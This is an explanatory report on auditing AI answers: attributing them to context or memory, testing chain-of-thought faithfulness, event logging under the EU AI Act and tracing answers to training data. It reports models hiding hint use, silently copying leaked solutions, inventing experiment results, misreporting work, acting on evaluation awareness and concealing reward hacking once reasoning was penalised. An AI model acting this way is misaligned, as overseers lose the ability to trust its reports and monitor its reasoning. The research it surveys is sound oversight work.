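The substitution test shows what a model does when its passages contradict its memory. The two usually agree in ordinary use, and a result under conflict doesn't show which one produced the original answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that such tests confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves a disagreement.

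The inference can fail in both directions. A model might answer 2007 from memory before the edit, yet switch to 1967 afterward. It might also take 2007 from passage 2 at first, then keep that answer after the edit only because 1967 is absurd.

Abbas and colleagues' figures show that a model can know a fact without using it. When given no passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed number for 220 of 425 claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those 220. The contrast method had an AUROC of only 0.65 at separating these 191 claims from the 29 in which the model kept its memorized number, because the model knew the number in both groups. When the model's memory and the passages agree, a detector has even less information to use.

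Philosophers of causation call the underlying problem *overdetermination*. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, hers breaks the bottle, but removing it still wouldn't save the bottle because Billy's would break it instead.

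The passage and memory might both push the model toward 2007, or the model might copy the year from the passage and use memory only when the passage is gone. In both cases, removing the passage doesn't change the answer. Mueller, writing about components inside neural networks, adds that causes there often add up instead of completely duplicating each other, in which case each has a measurable effect. The rise from 0.90 to 0.95 in the earlier example shows that the passages had such an effect, but not how much of the other 0.90 still came from memory once the passages were there.

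When a prompt contradicts what a model remembers, the prompt's wording also strongly affects which one the model follows. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims about the colors of things. Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt 90 percent of the time when it said that grass is "definitely purple" or used similarly confident wording. The same model followed the prompt only 14 percent of the time when it called the same kind of claim an unverified rumor.

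Small changes in a sentence can matter just as much. Farahani and Johansson (*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, 2024) asked an older retrieval model called ATLAS for the capital of Sweden. It answered Milan after reading that Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634, and Stockholm if the sentence left out Sweden. But it answered Milan with even higher confidence after reading only that Milan "became well-known in Sweden". This sensitivity to wording may be why earlier studies disagree so much. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a study in which models kept their memorized answer 47 percent of the time with another in which they followed the passage 96 percent of the time, and attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence.

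*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) examined cases without a conflict, using two small models and passages that agreed with what the models already knew. The researchers scrambled the input, restored individual activations and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring the activations that normally retrieve a memorized fact had about a fifth of its usual effect when a passage was present. They concluded that the models relied mainly on the passage. The comparison isn't clean, because they scrambled both the passage and the question's subject when there was a passage, but only the subject when there wasn't. This part of the study also used only 50 prompts.

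Brink and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from a passage it was given. Each training example made only one source available, so the two never conflicted. The researchers deleted the answer from the passage when the model already knew the fact and left it in when the model didn't. The probe was highly accurate on new examples of this kind. When memory and the passage could each supply the answer, it attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the passage.

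This agrees with Wadhwa and colleagues' result and is some evidence that models tend to take an answer from the input when it is there. But nobody has correct labels for the cases with two sufficient sources, so the 87.1 percent can't be checked. The probe may also partly detect whether the answer's words appear in the input. When Brink and colleagues put those words in an unrelated paragraph, so that the model had to rely on memory, the probe's score fell from above 0.9 on ordinary examples to 0.72.

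Attribution scores don't help much in detecting answers from memory. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six text segments attached, three from that collection and three from documents left out of the training. They tested whether four attribution methods, including ContextCite, could identify which segments were which. The best method got 52 percent right, where guessing would get 50. Strictly, this shows only that the scores don't reveal which segments a model trained on. It doesn't show that they fail to detect answers from memory, because a model can still read a familiar segment and use it.

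Trinh and colleagues also found that the three methods that score a segment by its effect on the probability of the response tended to give lower scores after the training. A passage that supports an answer can therefore look irrelevant only because the model was trained on the material. A reviewer who discarded low-scoring passages might lose the evidence needed to verify the answer.

A reviewer has better evidence that an answer came from the passages when the model can't answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for 97 percent of the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the number on its own. A reviewer could therefore ask the question without the passages, ideally several times in different wordings. If the model never gives the fact, its original answer very probably came from the passages. If it does give the fact, that answer could have come from either the passages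 or memory, and finding out where the model first learned the fact would require searching its training data.

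## Written reasoning as a record of why a model answered

When a passage and a model's memory agree, a reviewer usually can't tell which one produced the answer. The model's written reasoning may state a reason, such as "passage 2 dates the first iPhone to 2007, so the answer is 2007", which the reviewer can read without rerunning anything. This is good evidence only if the reasoning faithfully reports what determined the answer. Researchers test this by introducing a factor that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

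### The hint test

The factor is usually a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint's influence.

If 60 of 400 answers switch when a hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If 6 of the 60 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 54, and the disclosure rate is about 28 percent. Testers should therefore also repeat the questions without the hint to estimate how many answers switch by chance.

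*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B chose option E for an algebra problem. After a hint toward the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the derivation would have no reason to doubt it.

Turpin and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that models rationalize biased answers without mentioning the bias, as Angdembay and colleagues recount. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) studied newer models that write long chains of thought before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only a quarter of the time on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

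*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports much higher rates for two open models on hard science questions. According to four other language models used as judges, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of the changed answers from Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. These results don't show that Qwen discloses hints more often than Claude, since the two studies used different judges and probably different hints. But the gap between the two open models suggests that disclosure varies a lot from model to model.

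An auditor will often read a chain of thought and find nothing suspicious, so she needs to know what that silence is worth. Let π be the share of answers that some improper cue determined, and d the disclosure rate. If models never mention a cue they didn't use, then:

share of silent traces that hide a cue = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose an improper cue determined 10 percent of a model's answers. If the model's reasoning disclosed the cue in 25 percent of those cases, the cue would still have determined 7.7 percent of the answers whose reasoning didn't mention it, so reading the reasoning would barely reduce an auditor's suspicion. With a disclosure rate of 89.4 percent, the figure would be 1.2 percent. In practice, an auditor rarely knows the rate for her model and the kind of cue she is worried about. Reasoning that mentions an improper cue is much better evidence than reasoning that doesn't.

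### Frontier models in 2026

Anthropic has run something like a hint test on its newer models, but it checks the final message to the user instead of the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without disclosing it 70.1 percent of the time. The rate was higher for Opus 5 and lower for Mythos 5, though the latter difference could be due to chance. A user who received working code would have to check the reasoning or a log of the files the model opened to learn that the model had copied the answer.

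The same document has a score for "unfaithful thinking" that measures whether the reasoning would surprise somebody who had seen only the output. Reasoning that matched the output perfectly would get a good score even if it left out what determined both.

To look for such omissions, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had already decided to take it. In another transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It could not run code in that session, and the descriptions indicated that it was inventing the experiment.

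These cases come mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the problem is. Anthropic didn't consider any of them a sign of serious misalignment. A model also generated the descriptions, so they need checking too.

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings connected such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 percent isn't a measure of unfaithful reasoning, because it includes cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test. An auditor would want those cases counted separately from the ones where the model didn't mention a suspicion, since she can't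 find an unwritten suspicion by reading the model's reasoning.

Other evidence is more favorable. Anthropic described the written reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, as a good reflection of what the model went on to do. When system instructions pushed Mythos 5.1 to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was fake, the model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but went along with it in its answer. Anyone who could read the reasoning would learn something important that the answer concealed. But reasoning that predicts a model's next action well can still omit why the model took it.

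### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

The order of events in a chain of thought can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when nine open models seemed to settle on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text.

They split the reasoning into steps and took two readings at each. For the internal reading, they used a *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate activations into probabilities for possible next words, and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. The other reading was whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. An invented ten-step example might look like this:

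| | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed internally? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer in the text yet? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the readings match? | Yes | No | Yes |

The readings match at 5 of the 10 steps, for a score of 50 percent. The nine models averaged 61.9 percent across seven sets of reasoning problems. Scores varied widely with the type of problem, averaging about 78 percent on difficult science questions and 27 percent on a set of planning problems.

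Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches by type. In 58.0 percent, the text continued while the internal reading hardly changed. They call these *confabulated steps*, because the model appears to have already reached its answer but keeps writing what looks like deliberation. Replacing the text at these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so most of it seems to have had no effect on the answer.

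This undermines one of the more attractive features of written reasoning as a record, which is that it comes before the answer and so seems to have been written as the model was deciding. If the model settled on the answer at step 3, steps 4 to 7 are more like a justification written afterward.

The percentages are less reliable than the general finding. A step also counts as a mismatch when the answer appears in the text before the internal reading passes 0.3, so the 38.1 percent of steps that didn't match aren't all cases of early commitment. The text reading also can't distinguish a conclusion from a mention of the same answer as one option among several. On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 scored about 90 percent with 7 billion parameters, 19 percent with 14 billion and 90 percent with 32 billion. That looks more like a measurement problem than a real difference in how the three models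 reason.

The internal reading also tracks the probability of the correct answer, so when a model gets a question wrong, the reading doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

### When the answer is wrong

Reviews usually begin with a wrong answer. A bank's customer complains about an unsuitable mortgage, or a judge can't find a brief's quotation in the opinion it cites, and someone then checks the records. So a method for detecting unfaithful reasoning is most useful to an auditor if it works on wrong answers.

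Angdembay and colleagues tested a range of detection methods on FaithCoT-Bench, a public collection of reasoning traces from four models. People had read the traces and labeled each one as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

About 69 percent of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers. A detector can therefore score fairly well by flagging answers that are probably wrong, without detecting unfaithfulness. Such a detector doesn't help a reviewer who already knows the answer is wrong.

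One common method applies leave-one-out to the steps of the reasoning and averages the changes in the probability of the final answer, a:

score = (1/T) × Σ | P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i) |

T is the number of steps. If an answer has a probability of 0.95 with all three steps in place, 0.90 without the first, 0.65 without the second, and 0.95 without the third, the score is the average drop, (0.05 + 0.30 + 0)/3, or about 0.12. Faithful reasoning should score higher, since the answer should depend on it.

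In this collection, correct answers with unfaithful reasoning scored higher on average (0.405) than correct answers with faithful reasoning (0.230). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalization written around one answer fails when a step is removed. They therefore also tried reading the score in reverse.

The table gives the AUROC for three methods, where guessing again gets 0.5:

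| | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, read in reverse | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Entailment check on each step | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| A language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first row and the entailment check's overall figure come from a subset of 633 traces, and the other figures come from nearly the whole collection. On wrong answers, neither algorithmic method did detectably better than chance, nor did the others that Angdembay and colleagues tried. A method that used only whether the answer was wrong scored about 0.70 on all answers, higher than any of them.

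The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question and the reasoning but didn't see the correct answer. On wrong answers it ranked about two pairs in three correctly, and it did slightly worse within individual models, at 0.60 to 0.66. This accuracy might help an auditor choose which of 500 complaints to read first, but it is far too low to establish why a model gave one particular answer.

The labels are a weakness of the study. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and the labelers had little other evidence. They may have marked some explanations as unfaithful that were only unconvincing, and a judge model that agrees with them may share their mistakes. The study also can't exclude a modest effect on wrong answers, since the confidence interval for step removal extends to about 0.60, and none of the four models it tested is recent.

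Access to a model's internals could help an auditor judge whether its stated reasoning is faithful. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B could separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning when the model's answers were wrong, but a probe for Qwen-2.5-7B did so when the answers were correct instead. An auditor therefore couldn't assume that a method developed on one model would work on another.

The reasoning behind a wrong answer can also look ordinary. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases in which models misrepresent the work they have done. Often the reasoning contains no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." A reviewer can see that the report is false by checking it against the work, but she won't learn from the reasoning why the model misrepresented what it did.

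### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

Defenders of written reasoning point out that hint tests mostly use questions a model could answer without writing anything down. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for the next step, so its answer depends on what it wrote. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research showing that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task.

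In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere argued in a position paper by Korbak and colleagues that readable reasoning gives safety researchers a new opportunity. They also called this opportunity fragile (TNW, 2026). Earlier that year, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had given evidence that readable reasoning is useful in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one language model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. For one kind of cheating, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent (Naru News).

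Jia and colleagues offer a useful way to see how far this reply goes. They divide faithfulness into three properties, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning is enough to predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the shared information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
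- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a bank's assistant has to total 40 transactions before deciding whether a customer qualifies for a loan, and it can't do this without writing subtotals. If changing a subtotal would change the decision, the written reasoning is necessary, but it may still be incomplete. The bank might also have instructed the assistant to favor existing customers, and that instruction could have changed a close decision without appearing in the subtotals.

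Written reasoning can therefore give an auditor some of what she wants to know. If the complaint is about a wrong total, she can look for the step where the arithmetic went wrong. She can also learn that a particular figure entered the calculation, but she can't be sure whether the model read it in a bank statement or remembered it, because the subtotal would look the same either way. The reasoning also gives her no reliable evidence about the origin of the data or the version of the model, and she still has to open the source to check whether it supports the answer.

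Li and colleagues found that reasoning tended to help accuracy most in the settings where its timing matched the internal readings least, which seems to contradict the reply. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could need its first few written steps, settle on the answer and then keep writing. An auditor would then have to work out which part of a long trace mattered, probably by altering steps and rerunning the model.

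Models may also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with a method called recurrent depth. Tech Brew explains that such a model loops its internal computation back through itself instead of spelling out each intermediate step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information, but also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

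People dispute how much of this is due to the new design, and TNW points out that people on both sides had signed the 2025 paper. Pachocki said he wanted to stop "confused reporting" from setting off a race toward models that nobody can monitor. The trend matters more to an auditor than the cause, because a trace she could rely on for last year's model may be optional for this year's.

### Training for faithful reasoning

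Developers might be able to train models to include more of what influences their answers in their reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried this by changing how a model learns from its attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding a model that copies a hint and gets the right answer strengthens the direct connection from the hint to the answer. One of their four changes blocks that connection during the learning step, so the computation that produces the answer has access to the reasoning but not the prompt. The reward then mostly strengthens the connection that runs through the reasoning.

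Researchers trained small open models, of 1 to 12 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. The first was arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. The second was code repair problems in which a model could pass the visible tests by writing out a table of expected results without fixing the bug. The third was ordinary mathematics problems, to which the researchers added wrong hints only when testing the trained model. Their changes made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings the models also became less likely to follow wrong hints.

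This approach has an advantage for record-keeping because it doesn't reward the model for reasoning that looks honest. But it is hard to tell how well it worked. On one of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B ranked above Qwen3-8B, although Qwen had disclosed the hint far more often. They rely mainly on another measure, which only approximates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt and the reasoning. The experiments also don't establish whether the method works on a frontier model.

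Even a complete success would not settle the iPhone question, because a model could recall the year 2007 and write it in its reasoning without mentioning where it came from.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through shortcuts instead of doing the task, had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning, putting training pressure on the reasoning itself. This happened in a small training run outside any production model. The disclosure came with the release of Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer technical document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

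Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the course of the run:

- terms associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent

Someone who tracked only how often the reasoning mentioned hacks would have concluded that the training was working, but hacking had increased. If the 26 percent is roughly the growth in hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80.

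This could happen without the model planning anything, because training makes any behavior that avoids a penalty more likely. A model can avoid this penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut and not writing about it. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

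OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in 2025. According to Naru News, when OpenAI penalized a model's reasoning during training, the model cheated less often but still cheated, and it stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Exposing a model's reasoning to grading by accident also seems fairly easy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did so in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

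The same risk applies to any record that a developer grades during training. Suppose a bank scores its assistant's written explanations and trains the next version on the scores. Explanations that mention an awkward reason, such as an instruction to favor existing customers, will probably score lower. After enough training, the assistant may stop mentioning the reason but keep acting on it. Citations could become misleading in the same way if a developer rewards them for looking good to a checker. Managers create a similar problem when they punish people for reporting near misses and then treat the drop in reports as progress.

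Leaving the reasoning ungraded is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from moving too far from its original behavior. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. The penalty may have helped preserve this honest-sounding reasoning because it resembled what the original model would have written.

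An auditor who wants to rely on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether any grader saw it during training, directly or by accident. She can't find this out by reading the finished model's reasoning, because she is worried that grading removed the revealing parts. The answer would be in the developer's training records, if it kept them.

### Summaries in place of the original

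Many users never receive the original reasoning. Developer documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 described giving customers a summary of a reasoning model's chain of thought instead of the full text. The studies of open models used complete traces, so their results don't apply directly to the summaries customers see.

A summary of a model's reasoning can omit the sentence an auditor needs. Suppose the reasoning mentions an improper cue in 50 percent of the cases where the cue mattered, and the summary preserves 70 percent of those mentions. An auditor who sees only the summary then sees the cue in 35 percent of the cases. If the summary doesn't mention it, she can't tell whether it was missing from the original reasoning or the summarizer left it out. The summarizer could also hide a contradiction or present a guess as a firm reason.

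The provider may still have the full text. OpenAI reports that it monitors complete records of its models' work inside the company, including their chains of thought. A bank investigating a complaint about a chatbot it rents would have to ask the provider for the original, and its contract may not entitle it to a copy.

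## Records made outside the model: event logs and published training data

Citations and written reasoning come from the model under review. The software around the model can keep its own records, such as the time of a request, the passages it placed in the input and the version of the model that answered. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs like these.

### What EU law requires

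Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and software that screens job applications. An assistant that answers questions about the Eiffel Tower would normally fall outside the rule.

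The logs must provide an appropriate "level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. Traceability here concerns what happens while the system runs, so it is closer to an audit trail than traceability in the Pentagon's sense. The Act covers design documents separately, in Article 11.

Article 12 mostly specifies what the logs are for. They must help people notice when a system has become risky or has changed substantially, and help them monitor it in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a minimum list of contents:

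- when each use started and ended
- which database the system checked
- the input that produced a match
- who verified the result

Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves what to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each answer the system produces and giving every dataset and training run its own identifier. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or a lack of actual oversight. For example, a log might show that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether she read anything first.

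Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and banks must keep the logs with the other records that financial law requires. Six months alone could be too short for a case like the unsuitable mortgage in the first section, which a bank might discover much later.

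None of this applies yet, because amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The amendments did not change the logging duties themselves. A system already on the market by the relevant start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

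The Act also excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act covers a product sold for both civilian and military purposes, but not the armed forces' own use of it. Article 12 therefore won't give investigators a log of how a European army used a chatbot to plan a strike.

### A log entry for one cited answer

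For an answer like the one about the Eiffel Tower, a fairly minimal entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | May 14, 2026, 09:31:04 |
| User | Editor 18, travel brochure team |
| Model version | Fingerprint of the model file: 7be2… |
| Settings | Randomness 0.7, random seed 4417, instruction template 12 |
| Query | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? |
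| Retrieved passages | 1. Travel page, last edited 2021, fingerprint 9c41… (2 and 3 likewise) |
| Tool calls | One web search, 09:31:05, returned passages 1 to 3 |
| Output | "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall [1]." (09:31:07) |
| Human decision | Editor 18 approved the sentence for print, 09:40 |

A fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code that software computes from a file or text. If somebody changes 324 to 330 on the travel page, the new text will have a completely different hash. A reviewer who opens the page a year later can compute its hash and see whether the text has changed since the model received it. She can't recover the old text from the hash, so the operator should also store a copy of each passage.

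Hashes can also protect the log itself. The software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hash function. A toy version could multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. For entries of 12, 30 and 45, starting from zero, it gives these codes:

| | Original entry | Code | Code after someone changes entry 2 to 31 |
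|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 50 |

Anyone who saved the final code, 43, can tell that the log has changed. With the toy function, a forger could hide the change by also changing entry 3 to 38, which brings the final code back to 43. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that finding such a replacement is infeasible.

A forger who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every code after it. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest code to somebody outside the organization, such as an auditor. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since, not that they were true when the software wrote them or that the software logged everything.

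### What the log leaves open

A reviewer can answer the system question from the log, which records the model and its settings. The support question also becomes easier, because the reviewer can read the passage exactly as the model received it, even if the website has since changed. On the question of origin, the log records where the passages came from and how old they were. In the invented entry, she would see from the 2021 date that the page predates the antenna added in 2022. The log does not record where the model's training knowledge came from.

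If the log shows that the search ran only after the answer, the model did not use passage 1. Otherwise, the log can't be used to tell whether it did, because the entry would be the same whether the model read 324 in the passage or remembered it.

### Replaying the logged input

A reviewer can investigate whether the model used the travel page by rerunning the logged input with the page removed or with its figure changed to 342. These are the removal and substitution tests described earlier, and the log preserves what she needs to run them on the answer somebody complained about.

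An auditor should first replay the input unchanged. If the operator controls all sources of randomness and the model still gives a different answer, the log is probably missing something, such as an instruction that the software added to the prompt. If the model is an agent, meaning it carries out a task in several steps using tools, the auditor should supply the stored tool results instead of running the tools again. A new search could return different pages, and a repeated bank transfer would move real money.

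Outputs often vary between runs, though. Storing the random seed makes the model's random choices of tokens repeatable, but rounding can still change the result, because it depends on the order in which numbers are added. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and how the requests are grouped can affect the order in which the servers add numbers. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

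An organization that runs its own model can fix the order of the calculations, though this usually slows the model down. A customer who rents a model generally can't, and has to rely on repeated runs. Suppose a reviewer alters a passage and its citation disappears in one rerun. Selvam and Ghosh measured a 15 percent rate of variation for GPT-5.4, so the disappearance could easily be chance. If the citation disappears in all of five reruns, the probability of chance alone producing that result is about 0.15⁵, or less than 1 in 10,000, assuming the runs are independent.

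Replay also becomes impossible if the provider has retired the model and won't run it again. The reviewer then can't test the model identified in the log, and a newer version may behave differently. Organizations that expect investigations could keep their own copy of an open model, or require the provider to preserve the old version for as long as they keep the logs.

### Proposals for logging agents

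An agent needs a longer log than a single answer does, because an error can enter at any step. Rousek (2026), in *Engineering Governable Agentic Workflows with Large Language Models for Defence Decision Support*, proposes dividing an intelligence task among five roles, each of which leaves a stored record:

1. A planner breaks the request into smaller questions.
2. A retriever gathers documents and logs where they came from.
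3. A verifier marks each claim as supported, contested or unsupported.
4. A synthesizer writes the draft.
5. A reviewer checks the draft for gaps.

A human analyst approves the plan at the start and the report at the end. In Rousek's example, the question is whether a country is moving toward a rival bloc. The verifier marks a reported public statement as supported but a formal change of policy as contested, because no policy document is available. The final report has to include that uncertainty. If it were missing, an investigator could later find out which step had removed it.

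Rousek, who works at the University of Defence in Brno, defines traceability as being able to link each assertion to a source, which is closer to HemingwAI's definition than to the Pentagon's. He considers these links necessary but not sufficient, since the system may have missed relevant evidence or relied on outdated material. The verifier checks only whether the evidence supports a claim, so a claim the synthesizer wrote from memory could still pass.

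Rousek checked the framework for consistency and compared it with existing rules, but didn't run the workflow or ask analysts to evaluate it. The framework requires a minimum share of claims to have sources, but doesn't define how to calculate that share.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) sets a rule for agent outputs that have lasting consequences: "no durable state change without a record". Before an agent can save something to memory or put a plan into effect, the software must record the claim, its evidence, what has been tested, what is missing and a verdict. Later corrections add to the record without overwriting it.

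Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. A prediction program assigns high confidence to a plan, but its scores also show that the situation is unlike those it has data on. The record therefore lists the decision as postponed and includes a request for a drone observation, and the rescuers later take a different route. The example is invented, and Chang and Chang leave the evaluation to future work.

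Blocking an agent's action until a record exists is a good way to make a log complete, but the entries may still be unreliable. If a language model fills in the evidence and the verdict, those fields are self-explanations. An auditor should treat them differently from fields that the software can observe directly, such as the time or a drone's reading.

In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, Solomon proposes mandatory audit trails for the US military. An official ranked lieutenant colonel or higher would have to approve a language model's output before anyone used it in a crisis or for strategic planning. A decision log would store the prompt, the output and a brief justification. A new oversight committee would keep every output for at least five years, with a time stamp and the name of the supervising operator. The proposal covers intelligence summaries and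 logistics as well as the target selection that Senator Schiff's bill addresses.

This is a proposal for rules, not a report on a system that anyone has tried. Its strength is that it always identifies a responsible person. But the decision log doesn't explicitly include the model version, the settings or the retrieved passages. An investigator could find out who approved a recommendation but could not replay it unless the stored prompt contained the passages. The justification would be the approving officer's own account, which is useful but not independent evidence. Adding the missing fields would probably add little to the expense of storing every output for five years.

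### Matching an answer to published training data

Even a perfect log of this kind covers only what happened when the model answered. If the Eiffel Tower's height came from the model's weights, the sources for that figure are somewhere in the training data, which most leading developers keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

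Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all of this for the wording of an answer:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
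4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving more weight to rare words.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the developers sorted the data in advance. They treated every position in the text as the start of an entry and put the entries in order, like words in a dictionary. Any phrase in the data is the beginning of at least one entry, so a computer can find it among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list.

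In one example, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the phrase in the training data and displayed the documents containing it, often with links to the original web pages. A reader can then judge whether those pages are reliable.

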